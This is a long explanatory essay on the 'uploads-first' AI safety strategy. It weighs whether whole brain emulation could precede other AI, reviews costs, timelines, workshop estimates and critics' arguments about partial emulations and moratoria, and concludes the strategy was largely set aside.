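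Eth's condition is that work on emulation must not make neuromorphic AI more likely to come first. He thinks one technology, nanoscale neural probes, meets this condition. These tiny devices would record activity inside a living brain, including the chemistry within single cells. He doubts that slicing and imaging dead brains will ever capture enough detail, because neurons also compute within their branches and communicate through about ten common chemicals and some 200 less common ones. An emulation has to get these details right for one particular brain. The builders of neuromorphic AI need only general principles, and they can write their own methods where they don't know how the brain does something. Better probes should therefore help emulation more than neuromorphic AI.

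He grants that the probes would also help neuromorphic AI overtake de novo AI, but argues that this needn't matter. Emulation and neuromorphic AI rely on similar knowledge, so they will probably arrive close together, and a small push could reverse their order. De novo AI comes from a different field, so a small push is less likely to change whether it arrives before neuromorphic AI.

Suppose there are 100 possible futures without the probes. In 60 of them, de novo AI comes first and neuromorphic AI follows up to 40 years later. In the other 40, neuromorphic AI comes first and emulation follows up to ten years later. The gaps in each group are spread evenly from zero to the maximum. Suppose also that the probes bring neuromorphic AI forward by two years relative to de novo AI, and emulation forward by two years relative to neuromorphic AI.

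| What arrives first | Without probes | With probes | With probes, if all gaps are at most ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| De novo AI | 60 | 57 | 48 |
| Neuromorphic AI | 40 | 35 | 44 |
| Emulation | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Chance of a good outcome | 66.0% | 66.7% | 65.8% |

The last row uses the same success rates as before. In the middle column, the probes move three futures into the neuromorphic row and eight out of it, so they help, as Eth claims, but by less than one percentage point. In the right-hand column, de novo AI is as close to neuromorphic AI as emulation is, and the probes do slight harm. His argument therefore depends on a guess about timing, and a small loss of preparation time would cancel the gain in the middle column.

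Eth recommends speeding up the probes and not trying to slow down neuroscience. He thinks slowing a field is very hard when powerful people have a stake in it. Calls to slow down might lead researchers to dismiss all safety concerns, and if the careful researchers stopped, careless ones would be left doing the work. Fewer people work on probes than on the riskier technologies, so one more person makes more difference on probes.

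### The danger of getting halfway

The strongest statement of the opposing view is *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum that discusses the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Its author would welcome a true emulation and thinks running one would probably be worth the considerable risk, but objects to everything researchers would have to build on the way.

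The argument depends on partial brain emulations. These include anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful, such as an accurate long-term model of a single neuron, as well as the tools for making such things. Science usually advances through expensive, noisy and incomplete results, so it would be surprising if a project went years without useful data and then suddenly had everything it needed to emulate a person. AI developers could add any partial success to their own systems and train the result for whatever purpose they wanted.

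The essay plots the value of emulation research as a curve that falls below zero and stays there until the project is nearly complete. Solving between five and 95 per cent of the problems would be "quite bad", and a research programme is much more likely to end in that range than beyond it. Shulman's view that emulation is relatively all-or-nothing concerned the motives of a finished emulation, while the essay is about what other people could do with an unfinished one. Both could be right, since a half-built emulation might be useless as a person but still contain a learning method that others could use.

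Machine learning makes the problem worse. A project that can't measure some feature of real neurons might fill the gap by training a substitute until the whole system performs well. Finding a method that works is much easier than finding the one humans use, so each substitute would make the system more capable without making it much more like the person. The essay describes a hypothetical emulation that matches a human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverges as its inhuman way of learning takes over. Machine learning also weakens Eth's distinction between details and concepts, because an engineer with an accurate copy of a brain circuit can enlarge it and train it without learning why it works.

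Supporters of emulation have suggested ways to avoid the middle of the curve:

- **Keep everything secret until the end.** The essay considers a leakproof project of that size and length implausible.
- **Copy without understanding.** A perfect scanner would allow this, but nobody has one. A real project would have to test its methods on small pieces of brain, and anyone able to copy a whole brain could copy a small piece of cortex earlier.
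- **Leave out the brain's ability to learn.** Researchers could reproduce only fast electrical signals, so that rivals would never get the learning method. But the result would act like a person for perhaps a minute and couldn't form new ideas.

One commenter hoped that even 30-second people would be useful if enough of them consulted one another, as in Christiano's HCH. The author asked whether anyone would give such a group even a 20 per cent chance of saving the world, and what it could do that today's language models couldn't.

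Another commenter proposed starting with fruit flies and mice, since an emulated mouse would never take over the world. The author replied that somebody else could multiply the emulated mouse's cortex many times over and train it. The commenter expected that even a chimpanzee's brain that became superintelligent would probably be better for humanity than the products of today's AI companies. The author answered that, before reaching that point, the project would have given others what they needed to build something less friendly.

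The same commenter thought leaks hardly matter, because AI companies have no trouble improving their systems without help from neuroscience. The reply was that the uploads-first strategy assumes an emulated person can do something that existing AI can't. If that is true, the project must at some point put that ability into a computer for the first time, and if it is false, the emulated researchers are of little use. This is a good argument against emulating people for their intelligence. It is weaker if people are chosen for their character, since a rival gains little by stealing a trustworthy but unremarkable mind, but the strategy needs researchers with both intelligence and character.

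If governments paused AI, leaks from emulation research would matter more. The author doubts that anyone could stop people from doing theoretical work on AI, but thinks strong social disapproval might slow it for a long time. A respectable field that studied how brains produce intelligence would undermine that disapproval.

### Wiring diagrams as a possible exception

The sharpest disagreement in the comments on the essay was over connectomics, the mapping of which neurons connect to which. One critic accepted the case against full-emulation projects but wanted more brain mapping. He believed the cortex runs one fairly uniform learning method, which tens of thousands of papers have already studied in mice. In his view, a complete wiring diagram would add little because it shows a brain at one moment, not how it learns.

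By contrast, the parts of the brain that produce innate drives, such as loneliness or compassion, consist of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job. The critic estimates that researchers describe only about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take three centuries. A wiring diagram could show which groups to study first. Knowing how compassion works might help someone build a kind AI, and AI companies have little use for the information because they can make a capable system without it. Compassion is therefore a plausible example of the sort of topic Dai was looking for.

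The critic also thinks nobody will succeed in emulating a brain by copying it without understanding it. If engineers simulated every transistor in the circuits of the 1972 video game Pong, he says, the fastest modern computer couldn't run the game at its original speed. Emulating a brain would therefore require finding the method behind its circuits. Neuromorphic AI needs the same knowledge, so this argument strengthens the essay's case.

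The author believed the argument for connectomics only "a little bit". In the author's view, the research either never leads to a true emulation or produces something dangerous on the way to one. The author and the critic differ more deeply on how much risk to accept. The critic would trade a very small chance of bringing AI forward for a good chance of learning how to make it safe. He pointed out that a strict ban on such trades would rule out almost all published work on alignment. The author thinks people have made this trade many times with bad results, and that neither they nor their funders could tell which trades were worth making.

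### How much sooner

None of these arguments puts a number on the harm. A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates the effect of spending 100 million dollars on emulation before human-level AI arrives. The estimate is in an appendix that the memo's author says an AI model mostly wrote. The memo assumes that the world spends one to two billion dollars a year on neuroscience relevant to how brains compute, so 100 million dollars would buy about seven per cent of a year's work. It also assumes that neuroscience accounts for three per cent of progress in AI. Multiplying the two gives 0.21 per cent of a year's AI progress, or about 0.8 days. The memo's most pessimistic figures give about four days.

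The three per cent figure comes largely from the history of deep learning. The memo lists the field's main advances and counts those that depended on knowledge about brains, such as the original idea of a neural network, from 1958, and the convolutional networks of 1989, which process images. It finds that such knowledge made no meaningful contribution to most of the others, including the transformer design behind today's language models. The memo also considers the possibility that progress in AI stalls until a discovery about the brain restarts it. A 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years would save an average of one year per decade, or ten per cent, which is the high figure in the memo's range.

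According to the net-harm essay, few ideas have also passed from neuroscience to AI so far, because neuroscientists have emulated so little. The worry is about a project that gets much further. A one-in-a-thousand chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by two years also averages out at less than a day, so the two estimates are compatible. But the rare projects that get far are also the only ones that could produce an emulated researcher. The average therefore gives a donor good reason not to worry much about an ordinary grant, but it is a poor guide for planning a project large enough to succeed. The planner needs to know how many of the projects that get far would finish before somebody used their partial results to build dangerous AI.

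Some people may already be looking for those results. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to collect data that would help discover the brain's "core algorithm". If such a company found the algorithm but hadn't yet turned it into a dangerous AI, the author would see a better case for a crash project to emulate a person, because there would be less left to leak. In a related possibility that Salamon's talk raised, people use a limited AI that they can partly control to achieve emulation, and the emulated researchers then design the more powerful AI. Coupling would matter much less in that case, because a form of the AI that the strategy was meant to precede would already exist.

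## Why the strategy was largely set aside

The uploads-first strategy depended on brain emulation arriving before other forms of advanced AI, but other AI has developed faster. AI companies have trained language models that can write software, analyse data and draft papers without emulating anyone's brain, while nobody has produced a faithful emulation of even a worm. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* predicts artificial general intelligence within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that human emulation is probably a few decades away.

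Max Schons, who spent a year reviewing the field, initially hoped that copying human thought into machines would bring them closer to human values. He writes for Asimov Press that the speed of AI development has made him less certain of this, and he now emphasizes other uses, such as research on mental illness.

Emulation's failure to come first doesn't show that the uploads-first strategy was wrong. Only some of the reasons for dropping the strategy would have applied if emulation had come first.

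### How much of a brain anyone has copied

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews work on five species and estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The table combines its findings with those of Schons's essay and the memo.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring map | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | Complete | Basic crawling |
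| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete | Feeding in response to sugar, and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | None | Regions, such as 50,000 neurons of visual cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | None | Simplified activity with guessed wiring |

Laboratories have also imaged several whole brains of larval zebrafish, and people are now correcting the maps that software drew from the images.

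The worm C. elegans shows that emulating a brain takes more than a wiring diagram. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years, and a computer from the 1980s could run a simple model of its 302 neurons. The most advanced model, BAAIWorm, moves much as a worm does, but its synapses never change, so it can't learn, and it doesn't represent any particular worm. Researchers still lack data on how the neurons behave, as they did in 2008. A crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its width every second, which makes it very hard to film. The best recordings cover about half the neurons of a worm held still, and less than a third when it moves freely.

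In 2024, a group at Berkeley built a model of the fly brain from its complete wiring diagram. They sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons and let the activity spread, and the firing patterns matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. But they silenced most of the simulated brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model can't fly, court a mate or learn.

Also in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that also run AI). Simulating five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The simulation wasn't a copy of anyone's brain, because the researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, which is far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

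Schons thinks any real emulation would need a wiring diagram, some cells other than neurons, chemical signals such as hormones, accurate activity, and connections that change with experience. No existing model has all of these. The State of Brain Emulation Report (2025) sets a lower minimum standard, which requires nearly all the neurons and an accurate wiring diagram but doesn't list learning. A copy of a safety researcher could therefore meet that standard and still be unable to remember what she worked out that morning.

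### What a human brain would still need

Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and costs about $100 in recent zebrafish work. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the same review, budgets $100 billion for a human map, which would require a cost of just over a dollar per neuron. The trend in the summary reaches about a dollar per neuron by 2030.

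Checking the maps has been the most expensive step. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that pace, a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and that checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million would be enough. Researchers can swell tissue to 20 times its size so that ordinary light microscopes show the connections, they can mark each neuron with its own colour, and AI can do much of the checking. Nobody has yet combined these methods to map a whole mouse brain.

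For a human brain, the memo's author estimates a cost of perhaps $4 billion, with 16,000 microscopes running for a year. This assumes that someone can combine fast microscopes with a tissue preparation method that researchers have so far used with slower ones. According to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, a complete map of human synapses is currently far from technically or economically feasible.

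A scan also captures only one moment. To run an emulation for longer than a few minutes, its builders need to know how the person's synapses change with experience over hours and weeks. The most direct method the memo describes is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and destroy each one to see what changed. A million such measurements might cost $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are necessary. The memo predicts that an emulation with slightly wrong rules would be recognisable as the person but have altered emotions, learning and personality, like someone who has taken drugs for a long time. Such changes would be a serious problem for a strategy that chooses people for their character.

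Nobody has yet convincingly read a complex memory out of a preserved brain. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, is a partner in a campaign that plans to pay $100,000 for the first true demonstration.

### Whether the wiring is enough

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, doubts that even a perfect wiring diagram would reproduce a mind. A wiring diagram leaves out serotonin, dopamine and the many other chemicals that change how neurons work. In the worm, these chemicals affect every neuron and every synapse. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, probably without changing any connections between neurons.

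Bioengineer Barry Bentley gave related evidence at a workshop described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). Only about one per cent of worm neuron pairs with correlated activity are joined by a synapse, so signals must often travel by other routes.

Mandelbaum thinks this leaves two possibilities. The first is that software can reproduce a mind, but only by copying the brain in finer detail than whole neurons. Finer detail requires more measurement, and if the builders have to copy individual molecules, he thinks the project will be hopeless for a long time. The second is what he calls the biological theory, that consciousness depends on the particular machinery of living brains, so an emulation on an ordinary computer would have none. He considers this theory one of the few serious ones left but doesn't claim that it is true.

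He then asks whether uploads without consciousness would do any work. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so an upload that felt nothing might want nothing. Many philosophers also think that a mind can't have beliefs without desires. In that case, a billion uploads would be like giant calculators, and nobody would know how to motivate them.

This last step is the weakest. If an emulation reproduced everything that causes a researcher to get up and work, it would get up and work whether or not it felt anything. If it sat idle, it would be an inaccurate copy, and its builders would notice. The argument is stronger against an emulation made from wiring alone, but Zanichelli and colleagues already want maps that also label the molecules, and the most detailed model for which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated computing requirements in 2008 included the chemistry inside cells.

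Mandelbaum lists calmness, patience and energy among the things wiring leaves out, so a copy made from wiring alone could lose the temperament the strategy needs.

### The job went to machines that copy no one

In 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and run it on a large scale to work out how to align stronger AI. This plan resembled the uploads-first strategy, but with an AI model in place of an emulated human. OpenAI broke up the team the following year, but AI companies have continued to use their models in research, including safety research.

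The strategy's supporters expected emulated people to help build AI, but so far the help has gone the other way. In brain mapping, software has taken over much of the tracing that people once did by hand. The memo on emulation is a smaller example, since its author worked on it with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic.

Emulated researchers would also struggle to compete on price. By the memo's central estimate, one emulation would need about 20,000 of the GPUs that AI companies use, because it takes roughly that many to hold the state of its synapses in memory. At $2 per GPU per hour, running it would cost $40,000 an hour. Even at five times human speed, each hour of its thinking would cost $8,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. The same GPUs could run between 1,250 and 2,500 instances of a leading language model.

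Speed is a bigger problem. The simulation advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and at each step all the GPUs must finish and exchange results before any can continue. At five times human speed they have 20 microseconds per step, which is just about possible. At 100 times they have one microsecond, roughly the time a single message takes to cross the network and return. The memo therefore predicts that emulations will run at about human speed or a few times faster. Salamon's arithmetic used a speed-up of 1,000, at which a six-month lead amounts to 500 subjective years. At a speed-up of five, it amounts to two and a half.

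Better hardware could raise the limit. Developers could also train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. The memo suggests this might work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but expresses much less confidence about months or years. A safety project would need the copy's character to last at least that long.

If language models do the work, managers also can't rely on what colleagues know about a researcher's character. Colleagues who had known a researcher for 20 years could judge how she behaved under pressure, and the strategy was to apply that judgement to her emulation. A language model has no earlier life for colleagues to judge, and training it on her writing wouldn't solve the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a model trained on someone's diary. If a user asks it about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, it will probably make something up,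 whereas a true emulation would either remember the event or report that it didn't.

The memo's author doesn't think much was lost by setting the strategy aside. Developers can see far more of what happens inside a language model than inside a person, and they will have put much more work into training and testing it. The author also doubts that even a perfect copy of a good person would stay trustworthy in circumstances as strange as an emulation's. The comparison with a person is a little unfair, because an emulation would also be software, and its managers could record everything that happened in it. But nobody has practised interpreting emulations, and people will have studied language models for decades by the time one exists.

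### Which objections depend on the date

If AI research had stalled in 2010 and someone had produced an accurate emulation half a century later, it would not have come too late. The price would also matter less, because $8,000 an hour looks absurd mainly beside a cheaper machine that does the same work, and a government might well pay it for excellent safety research. The limit on speed would still be a problem, but it comes from today's chips, and better ones might remove it by then.

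The scan would still destroy the volunteer's brain, and the builders would have to show that they had copied her character. The memo's author thinks it quite possible that uploading someone would produce a person who is effectively drunk or insane. Trials on mice could reveal large errors but would do little to show whether a researcher had become slightly more reckless. These objections are reasons to expect the strategy to be hard and dangerous, but they don't show that it couldn't work.

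Mandelbaum's second possibility would defeat the strategy if it were true and if motives required feelings. The worry that emulation research would help others build brain-like AI would also apply in that other world, but it is an objection to doing the research, not to having emulations. The questions about whether a copy would stay loyal don't depend on the date.

The memo's author also objects to a more ambitious plan, in which engineers improve an emulated person step by step until she is superintelligent. Small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and making someone far cleverer would be a much larger change. The author thinks the effects would probably be harder to understand than those of changes to an AI whose design people control. The objection applies no matter when emulation arrives, but it doesn't apply to the original idea of running ordinary people fast and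 in large numbers.

Most of what has changed since 2011 therefore concerns timing. Someone who accepts the remaining risks could try to revive the strategy by speeding up emulation or slowing down AI.

### Copying faster, or less exactly

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports ambitious technologies, has held workshops on the first option. Sandberg co-chaired the 2023 workshop, which brought about 30 researchers to Oxfordshire. Its organisers said the strategy could work only if AI did not arrive extremely soon, a concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and rushing did not create other risks or ethical problems.

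The participants disagreed about the first two. Robert McIntyre of the company Nectome discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought scanning one could take a year and cost less than $100 million. Lisa Thiergart said she had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. Jacob Cannell argued that emulation would be economically viable only if it cost no more than AI, but by the memo's figures it would cost far more.

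About 60 people met in Berkeley the next year. Participants compared exact emulation with a cheaper kind they called "lo-fi" (Rao 2024, *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop*). Exact emulation starts from a map of the brain, while the lo-fi method trains an AI model to reproduce extensive recordings of brain activity and behaviour. A group at the 2023 workshop had proposed filming a mouse for its whole life, training a virtual twin on the recordings, and then scanning the real mouse's brain to check the twin. They thought this would cost about $10 million.

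The participants in Berkeley estimated that exact human emulation would cost $2 billion to $4 billion and take about ten years, and that a lo-fi human would cost $1 billion to $2 billion and take seven. Rao calls these ballpark figures and notes that not everybody agreed. The institute was then planning a $20 million programme of grants and prizes, including $1 million for a lo-fi mouse. The whole $20 million would have covered at most two per cent of the estimated cost of a lo-fi human.

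One group at the workshop described emulations as "aligned by default", and the case for exact emulation was that a good enough copy of a person would share people's interests. Dearnaley pointed out that having human values is different from caring about other humans. Maria Avramidou, who spoke about value drift, thought that emulations should start with human values but that their environment would determine how those values changed. She wanted people to shape that environment.

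The lo-fi method saves time by giving up some of what made emulation attractive. Participants said that data was lacking and that it would be difficult to cover enough situations, so the model might fail in new ones. Imitations trained on a person's behaviour have the same weakness. Participants also saw an advantage in how easily engineers could modify a lo-fi mind, but this is at least as much of a danger for a strategy that depends on a trusted person staying the same.

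### Making room by slowing AI

The second option is to hold AI back while people become more capable. Yudkowsky thinks people would need to increase human intelligence before they could solve the problem, and Wyeth wants governments or companies to pause the more dangerous kinds of AI while others build emulations. Enhancement might not be quicker than emulation. Participants in Berkeley estimated that the first baby with an edited genome could be born in less than five years, for $10 million to $100 million, but the child would need about 20 more years to become a researcher. They also noted that cleverer people might build unsafe AI sooner.

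Some writers think that a world with many emulated people, whom they call digital people, would handle AI better even if no single project were in charge. One gives four reasons:

- AI developers could consult digital people more cheaply and quickly than biological ones, so people could supervise more of what AI systems do.
- Digital people would narrow the gap between people and AI, as Bostrom also thought.
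- They could do much of the work that companies want from AI, which would weaken the incentive to build it.
- Society would have learned to police large computers, because it would already have dealt with digital criminals.

At the memo's prices, the first and third reasons fail, because consulting an emulation would cost far more than consulting an ordinary expert. The other reasons depend less on price. The same writer concedes that a world of digital people might grow so fast that it would spend more on AI anyway. Someone else replied that they would rather slow emulation down, because cruel people could create huge numbers of digital minds and make them suffer.

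The author of the memo thinks emulation could matter only if there were a worldwide moratorium on AI, and estimates how much early spending would help in that case. Suppose that the moratorium has the same chance h of collapsing each month, and that emulation takes T = 12 months once advanced AI can help to build it. Spending money now might make emulation arrive Δ months sooner. This matters only if the moratorium lasts until the earlier date and collapses before the later one, and the chance of that is about

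h × Δ × e^(−hT).

The chance is highest, at Δ/(eT), when h = 1/T, meaning the moratorium lasts on average as long as emulation takes to build. The author thinks $100 million would save about 0.3 months, so the chance is at most 0.3/(2.718 × 12), or 0.9 per cent, and more plausibly about 0.3 per cent. The author also puts the chance of a world that has such a moratorium and can use emulations at one per cent, and guesses that emulations would then lower the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying the three gives 0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1, or three in a million. All three are rough guesses, but if the 0.3 months is about right, the result would stay small even if the other two were several times higher.

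A moratorium also needs somebody to enforce it. In an online exchange about uploading, a critic objected that the plan assumes a single dominant power whose uploads work on safety rather than on making AI more capable. People would then fight over who held that power and whom it uploaded, and those who expected to lose would try to stop the project. A treaty might replace the single power if its members could inspect one another's computers and stop anyone who didn't join.

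A defender of uploading replied that nobody is running a trillion-dollar race to build uploads, so a small number of players could agree on rules for them. Once brilliant uploaded scientists could run ten times faster than normal, there would be less reason to build anything stronger, and the uploads might earn enough to buy most of the GPUs a rival would need. But if an upload costs $40,000 an hour and does the work of at most five people, it would lose money on almost any job, and its owners couldn't afford the GPUs.

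A long pause would also reduce the need for emulations. If governments could hold AI back for 50 years, biological researchers could use that time to work on safety, and nobody would have to be scanned. Emulation adds most if the pause is long enough to build emulations but too short for biological researchers to finish the safety work. Emulations that run only a few times faster than people would then have to finish it in the time left.
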